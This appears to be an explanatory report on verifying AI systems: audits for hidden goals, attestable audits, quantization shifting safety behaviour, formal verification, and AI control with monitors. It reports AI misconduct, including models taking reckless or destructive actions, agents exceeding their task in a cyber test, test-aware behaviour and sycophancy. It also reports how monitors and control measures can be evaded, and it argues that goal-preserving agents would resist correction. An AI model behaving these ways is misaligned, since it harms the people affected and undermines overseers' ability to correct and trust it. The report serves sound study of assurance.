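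This helps a defender who has already caught the backdoor activating several times, but not one who has no examples of the trigger, as is usual in an audit. It also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers or write directly into the weights.

These results are most relevant when the developer may be dishonest. A developer's statement that outside experts examined all the weights and found nothing can't rule out a backdoor that the developer carefully hid. But the theorems give no reason to think that auditors can't find a goal that arose by accident, since nobody has used cryptography to conceal it.

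### What audits have found in released models

Audits find faults in real models, including some that we would misread if we relied on ordinary testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete users' tasks. Someone who saw only the actions might blame carelessness. But the company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognised the actions as transgressions as it carried them out, so more instructions about what is forbidden probably wouldn't fix the problem.

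Repeating the same audit on successive models also shows whether training is helping. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including risky actions that nobody had asked for, although it was slightly easier to mislead with harmful system prompts. Anthropic's risk ratings are a developer's judgement of its own product, but incidents during testing have led it to raise at least one of them. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept that rating for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

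Researchers can use models with planted goals to improve auditing methods. In a real model nobody knows the right answer, so a tool's alarming results may be accurate or just noise. Using AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering towards honesty made the auditor worse, and that Petri's reports helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With the reports, the auditor identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. An auditor who knows this can use Petri alongside ordinary questioning rather than in place of it.

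A regulator could ask a developer to test its own audit in the same way. The auditors would receive a batch of models, some with planted goals, without being told which. The results would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for the auditors and their methods. The batch should include goals planted in several ways, because average success on AuditBench ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

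## Connecting a test result to the system in use

An alignment audit examines one copy of a model for a few days or weeks, and people may then use the model for a year. Anyone who relies on the audit during that year is making an argument like this:

1. System M passed test A.
2. The system now running is M.
3. Passing A is evidence of good conduct in this use.
4. So there is evidence of good conduct here.

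Signatures, attestation and proofs of inference can support the identity claim, that the running system is M, but not the relevance claim, that passing A is evidence of good conduct in this use. If A is a spelling test, a regulator with perfect proof that M passed it and that M is the system in use still wouldn't know whether M deceives its users.

The argument fails without the identity claim too, which is the danger in testing a model through an unofficial reseller.

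### A certificate with every answer

A developer may refuse to hand over its weights, and an auditor may refuse to show the developer its test questions, since the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for the two to run an audit anyway and attach the score to every answer users receive. It relies on trusted execution environments and works in four stages:

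1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer sends encrypted weights into a protected environment, where software makes a smaller, compressed copy. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads a model, and the auditor loads a test, into a fresh environment. The software runs the test and releases only an overall score. The hardware signs a report that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
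3. **Publication.** Both reports go into a public log.
4. **Use.** The environment that serves users fetches the reports and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed certificate linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The hardware therefore supports both the identity claim and the claim that M got a particular score on A. A user who receives a harmful answer can show a regulator the certificate as proof that a model with that score produced the answer.

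The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon's protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They repeated the tests without protection, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| | Protected processor | Unprotected processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
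| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their prices, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for the unprotected processor ($2.61 / $0.12), so it seems to leave out the cost of protection.

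The mistake matters little for the design, because most of the overhead comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal running. That estimate may be too high, since protection barely slowed the busy GPU that Cai and colleagues tested.

An auditor should also check the cryptography, because the prototype's encryption uses one of the elliptic curves whose security is now in doubt. The design works with post-quantum methods too.

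### When the audited copy isn't the one in use

The preparation stage compresses the model because some protected environments can't hold a large one. The auditor tests the compressed copy, while the developer serves the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation of an audit of the original.

The hardware can prove that the compressed copy came from the original. But the original passed the test, and the copy is the system now running, so the certificate attaches the original's score to the copy's answers. The argument also needs the premise that compression didn't change the behaviour being tested.

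The toxicity results don't establish this. Rates of 2.4% and 2.6% mean 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. With so few prompts, the comparison would probably miss a real difference of two percentage points, which would nearly double the rate.

Compression rounds a model's weights, which can change whether the model refuses a request. At 4 bits, each weight can take only one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models on 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, so an audit of the compressed copy would have made the original look about ten percentage points safer than it was. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising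 harm.

Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, versus 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test. Random changes of the same size as the rounding errors had an average effect close to zero, so the shifts depended on the particular errors each compression method made.

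Schnabl and colleagues defend the preparation stage partly by arguing that the smaller copy performs comparably. But good performance doesn't guarantee that the copy still refuses what the original refused. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found ten cases where a compressed model kept acceptable quality scores while its refusals became materially worse.

Hidden traits, which alignment audits are meant to find, may be even less predictable. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) used subliminal learning to give a model a preference for pandas. At 16 bits, the model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, against 17% for models trained on neutral data. One 4-bit method raised the rate to about 64% and another cut it to about 29%, even though their rounding errors were almost the same size. The preference was much more stable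 in models that had learned it from text openly mentioning pandas. The experiment used one model and a harmless trait, and Masud and Shefa couldn't separate the effect of covert training from that of larger changes to the weights.

All of these shifts came from ordinary compression. Kaya also cites earlier research showing that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. Such a model would deceive an auditor who tested the original if users got the compressed copy. Schnabl and colleagues' preparation stage puts compression before testing, so the auditor would be testing the bad version. But the attack still shows that a signed record of compression is not evidence that the two versions behave alike.

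The approximation may have been sound for this prototype. In their own comparison of compression levels, Schnabl and colleagues used the 4-bit format Q4_K_M, which didn't significantly shift either of the two models that Kaya tested with it. But none of Kaya's measurements predicted which compressed copies would change, so a developer would have to test each copy against its original. Serving the copy that the auditor tested would be simpler, and the protocol also allows this.

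### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even when the hash in use matches the audited one, the relevance claim can be false. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States that met federal emissions limits only during testing. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company pleaded guilty in March 2017 and had to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

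The cars had passed the test, and nobody had tampered with them afterwards. The software in a customer's car would have had the same hash as the software in the test laboratory, because the cheating code was part of the approved product. But the laboratory results did not show how the cars would behave on the road.

Regulators responded by changing the tests. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software, and from 2016 the European Commission required measurements with portable equipment while cars were being driven.

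AI auditors have a harder job in one respect. Someone at Volkswagen had to write the code that detected the test, and an investigator could look for it. A language model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and there would be no separate piece of code to find. Claude Fable 5.2 may be an example, because it cheated much less in peralice's experiment once its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

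### Same weights, different conduct

A test result can also fail to apply to the system in use when neither the developer nor the model is cheating. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two hospitals whose systems behave differently but use identical weights, so a test of the weights alone can't distinguish them. One hospital passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, which answers it. The other has added instructions for the model to get the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering.

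In their notation, a system's conduct is *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the weights and *S* is the surrounding software, including prompts, memory, tools and interface. *C* is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. Testing *M* establishes *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 existing benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. They then collected 180 conversations from three models, each with four sets of instructions. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With only 15 conversations for each combination of model and instructions, a small effect on GPT-4o could have gone unnoticed, but the difference between the two models is large. An auditor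 therefore can't test the model and the instructions separately and add up the results.

One objection is that only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison matters, and propose testing different models in the same surrounding software. Another objection is that companies already monitor their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks and customer retention measure progress toward the company's goals, which may not be the user's. The case of GPT-4o supports their reply, since thumbs-up ratings contributed to its sycophancy.

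The hospital example proves that the weights alone don't determine how a system behaves, but it doesn't measure how much behaviour varies between real deployments. A test of the weights can still be useful evidence. If a model invents drug interactions in half its tests, a hospital has good reason to avoid it, whatever instructions the hospital plans to add. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that such tests aren't enough on their own.

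An auditor can test the weights and the surrounding software together, and hashes can later confirm that both are unchanged. *Attestable Audits* doesn't fully do this. Its serving environment checks that the model's hash matches the audited one, but it doesn't check that the system prompt matches the one used in the test. A stricter version could check the prompt as well.

A hash can't cover the context in which a system is used. If a hospital gives patients a system that it tested with pharmacists, every file stays the same, but patients may ask vaguer questions and miss errors that a pharmacist would catch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns about applying results from people who are familiar with AI tools to people who aren't.

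### When a result carries over

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent real use, and good results must extend beyond the particular questions asked. The last condition can fail when a request is only slightly reworded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

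The number of test prompts needed depends on the failure rate that matters. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without a harmful answer would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would cut it only to about 44%. Proof that the test was genuine and that the same model is running wouldn't lower either probability further.

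Whether the test inputs represent real use depends on how narrowly the developer defines that use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses self-driving cars as its model. A safety result for a self-driving car applies to particular places, roads, weather and traffic, and extending it to other conditions requires new evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators require similar boundaries for AI systems, covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. These boundaries are much easier to set for a system that sorts insurance claims than for a general chatbot, whose users can ask anything.

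These conditions can be turned into a list of events that should void a result:

| For the result to carry over | Events that should void it |
|---|---|
| The weights in use are the tested ones, at the tested precision | New weights, a different compression method or an add-on |
| The test included the prompts, filters, tools and memory that users get | A change to any of these, wider permissions for a tool, or more stored memory than the test covered |
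| The test inputs resemble real requests | A new task, language or group of users, or less human supervision |
| The test could detect the failure rate that matters | A large rise in use, or a new use in which rarer failures would be serious |
| The model behaves the same way in the test and in use | Evidence that recognising the test changed its behaviour, or worse results from monitoring real use |
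| The identity check is reliable | A stolen key, a broken algorithm or a successful attack on the hardware |

A later leak of the test questions needn't void the result, because weights that have stayed fixed since the test can't have been trained on the leaked questions. But the auditor would need new questions to test the next version.

A voided result doesn't mean the system has become unsafe, since the change may be a repair, like OpenAI's new prompt for GPT-4o. Developers need to be able to make urgent fixes without waiting for a full audit. A regulator could allow this if they mark the old result as outdated and repeat the affected tests by a fixed deadline.

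## Proving behaviour against a written specification

In formal verification, engineers write a specification that states in mathematical language what a program must do. They then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, including those that testers could not check. A computer checks each step of the proof.

A proof of behaviour shows that every answer a system gives will have some stated property. This is more than an integrity guarantee provides, since even a program full of bugs can have one. A proof of inference, for example, shows only that particular weights produced an answer. A proof of behaviour still provides less than a value guarantee, because it covers only what somebody wrote in the specification.

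### A proved program with useless answers

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes a program that is supposed to split a number into two factors. The specification is that, given a number *C*, the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that always returns 1 and *C* meets it, and the proof takes one line, since 1 × *C* = *C* for every *C*. That proof covers infinitely many numbers, which no amount of testing could do. But someone who enters 14 and hopes for 2 and 7 will get 1 and 14.

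Smith then adds that neither factor may be 1, and notes that the program could now return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would rule that out, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, which has no such factors.

These gaps are easy to spot because everyone knows what factoring is for. A specification of "don't harm the user" would be much harder to check. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they show only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had earlier opened a critique of program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches the intuitive one. A proof can't show this, because the intuitive definition isn't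 written in mathematics.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the alarm, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith argues that a proof of the station's software would probably not have prevented this. Programmers build software around a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that matters to them. The designers at Thule hadn't allowed for reflections from the moon, so they would probably have left the moon out of a formal specification too. A proof relates a program to its model and doesn't show that the model is accurate. Smith said that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. He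 also gives the example of traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal. A bicycle may not contain enough metal to change the light.

Smith saw some value in verification, because writing a specification forces engineers to state their assumptions, and they often find bugs while trying to complete the proof. But he regarded a proof as extra insurance on top of experience in real use. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements doesn't address the main cause of these accidents.

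### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing the model of the world down and making it part of the guarantee. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the designers don't know.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
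- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write emails and wants patients' records to stay among its staff. It routes these emails through a short program that forwards each one to the mail server only if the recipient's address is on the staff list. The specification forbids sending a message to any other address. The world model assumes that an email reaches only the person it is addressed to. Engineers can prove that the program meets the specification whatever the language model writes, so the proof holds even if the language model has a secret loyalty that every audit missed.

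The proof has a real advantage over testing, but it doesn't change the language model's goals. The guarantee can also fail in practice. If a nurse's account automatically forwards mail to a private address, the world model is wrong. If the language model sends a patient's record to a colleague who has no reason to see it, the world model may be right and the proof still holds, but the specification didn't capture what the hospital wanted.

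Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Only a proof against a Level 7 specification would come close to a value guarantee, and nobody has written such a specification. Most real specifications use a proxy, something easier to define than harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. The specification therefore has to become more accurate as the AI gets better at finding gaps in it.

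Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an *ε* of one in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and monitoring it for events that contradict the world model. If one occurs, a simpler backup system would take over. Engineers still have to estimate *ε* from evidence about the world, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that evidence.

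### Hardware that runs only proven code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building computers that require proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The hardware would check the proof and run the software only if the proof passed. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it is quick, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long. People could therefore use code from an AI they didn't trust, as long as they trusted the checker and the specification.

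This approach wouldn't certify today's language models. Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of a language model look too messy to verify, so they expect that the software people finally run will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as code that engineers could verify.

The title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems the "only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable and malicious AI may find it. This reasoning works for a machine that engineers have described completely, although a proof might exist and be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't rule out attacks that exploit what the description leaves out. For example,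 researchers defeated protected hardware by putting a circuit board between a processor and its memory, without breaking the hardware's mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro also want formal models of physical tampering, which they list among the unsolved problems.

They would keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They recommend starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, before trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

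### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares these plans with what engineers have achieved. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the landing software for internal bugs. The proof didn't cover the descent, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

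Dickson thinks the most worrying uses of AI are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Dalrymple's co-author Ammann, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, a checker could clear a virus by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This conservative rule would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but the checker wouldn't have to simulate a whole body.

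The biology needed for such a proof may still be out of reach. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds notes that much of human biology is still unidentified, and that proposals to verify DNA would require quantum chemistry far beyond current methods. The rule is also narrower than "harmless", since a virus that killed wheat would pass. A proof that DNA meets the rule would still be worth having, as long as nobody presented it as proof that the DNA is harmless.

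Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on zero failures. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for limits on risk. Dickson's charge fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they write about making harmful actions "provably impossible".

Proponents expect to improve specifications gradually. Ammann suggests having AI search a draft for surprising consequences so that people can revise it, much as Smith revised his factoring rule. This would find many mistakes, but somebody still has to recognise each surprising consequence as a mistake.

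In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design new systems to be verifiable. One commenter agrees that a program could come with a proof that it does what its owner wants and resists attack, but doubts that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach. Proofs are therefore much better suited to protecting a particular system than to showing that it is no threat to others.

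Ammann accepts much of this. She recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She says the approach is meant to contain a dangerous system while people get useful work out of it, not to guide the AI's goals or intentions. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology, which containment seems to need if the AI can manipulate the people who read its answers. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which leaves it almost no room to hide a message. This proposal applies only to questions with a provably unique answer, and few of the questions people ask an AI have one.

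Dickson's last objection is that, even with a perfect proof about a machine, people still need a way to know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann answers with cryptographic authentication and hardware that nobody has tampered with. A proof of behaviour therefore needs an integrity guarantee before it applies to a running system.

### Cheaper proofs in 2026

Until recently, few organisations could afford formal proofs, but AI has quickly changed that. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised a proof of the prime number theorem in Lean in three weeks. An earlier effort had taken dozens of people more than a year. By September, Anthropic had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem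 that fits the margin* (2026).

AI can also prove properties of working software. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and that the proof has 32,000 lines.

Claude proved a slightly different claim from the plain-language one. It covered only files smaller than one gibibyte, a limit Claude chose because it was enough to complete the proof. A later version, which Lean (2026) presented in June, replaced the limit with a condition on the maximum output size. Neither version requires the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also return the original, so it would meet the same specification without compressing anything.

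In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had a Claude agent attack the new zlib without telling it about the proofs. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it had found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program. This is good evidence that proofs work for the code they cover, and a reason to check exactly which code that is.

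When proofs are easy to produce, the proof checker also becomes more important, because nobody will read 13 million lines. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted. A researcher had found the flaw with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Lean fixed another. Trail of Bits then used a further bug to get a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past the checker. Independent checkers reduce the risk, but the researcher who discovered the second July flaw showed that an attacker could use one false proof to exploit both that flaw and a separate bug in another checker. An auditor should run a proof through several up-to-date checkers, especially if an untrusted AI wrote it.

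The auditor can leave the proof to the checkers, but must read the theorem and every definition it uses. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", because it covers every input, but the specification can be. An AI that writes both the code and the proof can most easily satisfy Smith's first factoring rule by returning 1 and *C*, and its proof will be valid.

De Moura expects writing specifications to become the core of software engineering. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark similarly imagines that people will write the specification while AI supplies the code and the proof. AI can also help with the specification by explaining it in plain language or finding cases where two drafts would give different results.

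But some disagreements are about what the software should do, not how the specification is worded. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device. In the hospital example, doctors may want any colleague to be able to see a record in an emergency, while patients may want to approve each person. The hospital still has to choose between these policies, even though AI can write a precise specification for either one and prove that the software follows it.

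### Agents that prove things about their successors

Alignment theorists have studied a version of this problem in which the AI itself does the proving. They imagine an agent that can rewrite itself or build a better version, which can then do the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent "tiling itself" and asks how the original can trust later versions to keep similar goals.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with goals would usually try to preserve them, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. An agent that wants to collect books, for example, would resist a change that made it want to burn them.

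In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why an agent might be unable to prove that its successor was safe, even if it wanted to. In simplified form, the difficulty arises like this:

1. The agent reasons from a set of axioms, *T*. It takes an action only if *T* proves that the action serves its goal, *G*.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
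3. Before it can approve the successor, it must prove that the successor's actions will serve *G*. All it knows is that the successor will have a proof from *T* for each one.
4. It therefore needs to prove that whatever *T* proves about those actions is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out the last step. It states that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can prove *P* itself. If *T* could prove the quoted sentence for every *P*, it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. So if *T*'s axioms are free of contradictions, *T* can't prove in general that what it proves is true.

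The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, because it can use its stronger axioms to prove the weaker ones sound. But each successor would need weaker axioms than the last, so the chain would eventually end. Theorists call this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around it, each with drawbacks.

Even if somebody removed the obstacle completely, the method would show only that the millionth version of an agent had the same goal as the first, much as a matching hash shows that a copy has the same bits as the original. The argument doesn't depend on what *G* is, so the same method would work for an agent that wanted to cure malaria and for one that wanted as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. If training had given the first version the wrong goal, every later version would have it too.

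Preserving a wrong goal could be worse than losing it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and the model did nothing to prevent it. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would have a reason to resist correction, which would replace the goal it was trying to protect. A developer who claims that each new model reliably inherits the goals of the last should also have evidence that the original goals were right, and a way to change them if they weren't.

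## Limiting harm when the model's values are unknown

A developer who can't show that a model's goals are right can still limit the damage wrong goals would do, an approach researchers call control. The developer restricts what the model can reach, monitors what it does, and has people review the riskiest actions. The developer then claims that harm will stay within a stated bound even if the model is trying to cause it.

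Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer could make that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

- **Inability:** it couldn't, even with no restrictions.
- **Control:** it couldn't with the restrictions in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to believe judge it to be safe.

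A trustworthiness argument comes closest to a value guarantee. A control argument does not show whether the model's goals are good, and it would still hold if they were terrible.

### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its invoices. The bank's software lets the agent pay only approved suppliers, at most £1,000 at a time and 20 times a day, and an accountant checks the account every evening. Whatever its goals and however capable it is, the agent can misspend at most £20,000 before the accountant checks, as long as it can't change the limits.

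The company then adds an AI monitor that checks each payment before it goes out and catches 95% of the bad ones. If the company suspends the agent at the first catch, an average of 0.05/0.95 bad payments get through, so the expected loss falls to about £53. But this assumes that every bad payment has an independent 5% chance of passing. If the monitor always misses one kind of false invoice and the agent sends only that kind, the loss is again £20,000, the most the agent's permissions allow.

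Neither figure covers harms that the company left out, such as the agent revealing suppliers' bank details. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers list unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the server, and then argue that each is unlikely. A control claim therefore depends on a specification, which can have gaps.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans, in which control is a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. The company would treat the model like an employee who may be working against it. The restrictions can be tighter than any employee would tolerate, because an AI agent often does only one kind of job. A coding agent might be allowed to read the internet but write to only a few listed sites, which would be impractical for a human engineer.

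Blocking an action doesn't always prevent harm. If a monitor stops an AI driver from steering into a wall, something else still has to steer the car. Shah and colleagues point out that a safer but weaker model may be unable to take over a stronger one's task, so the developer also has to test the fallback.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to tighten its controls in 2026 after agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The new access limits and monitoring apply to any future agent, whatever its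 reasons for exceeding its task.

### Estimating the bound

Developers test the safeguards with what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation. A red team plays the attacker by prompting or retraining the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real harm, and the developers measure how often the attempts succeed. They don't need to know the model's actual goals, because the red team gives it bad ones.

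Clymer and colleagues note that a red team has advantages over a misaligned model. The team knows the defences, can try repeatedly, and can use AI to help. But a failed attack may only mean that the team wasn't good enough. Anderson (1972) made this point to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, writing about "tiger teams" that tested computers by trying to break into them. Every known tiger team had succeeded. If one ever failed, Anderson wrote, the only fair conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

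That is too strict for control, where a failed attack by a skilled team with every advantage is some evidence. Clymer and colleagues would strengthen that evidence with a margin of safety, showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the harmful task. The result is still an estimate. Their example of an acceptable threshold is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the system is in use, which is too small for any red team to measure directly.

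### The integrity that control needs

A control evaluation tests one set of safeguards. Its result applies later only if every action passes through the monitor and the monitor is the same one the red team tested, unaltered. These are integrity claims, and signatures and attestation can support them for a monitor as they do for any other model. Besides the monitor's weights, an auditor should check its prompt, its alarm threshold, and the list of permissions.

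The controlled model's weights also have to be secure. Clymer and colleagues make this a precondition because a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards.

Anderson's study provides a stricter standard. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them would be malicious and able to write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

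- It must be **tamperproof**, since an attacker who can alter it can get past it.
- The system must **always invoke** it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be **small enough to verify**, so that analysis and testing can be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

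| Condition | A short program that enforces permissions | An AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tamperproof | Achievable, if the agent can't write to it | Achievable for its files and settings, in the same way |
| Always invoked | Achievable, if every action has to pass through it | Achievable, but expensive for a large monitor |
| Small enough to verify | Yes | No |

Cost makes the second condition harder for AI monitors to meet. Shah and colleagues expect developers to have a cheap monitor check everything and pass only suspicious actions to a better one. If the cheap monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and the better one catches 99% of those it receives, together they catch about 89%. A developer who reported only the 99% would overstate how many harmful actions are caught, because the better monitor never receives the 10% that the cheap one misses.

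AI monitors fall far short of the third condition. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. A monitor with 100 billion weights has over 300,000 times as many weights as GCOS III had instructions, and programmers can't read weights the way they could read those instructions.

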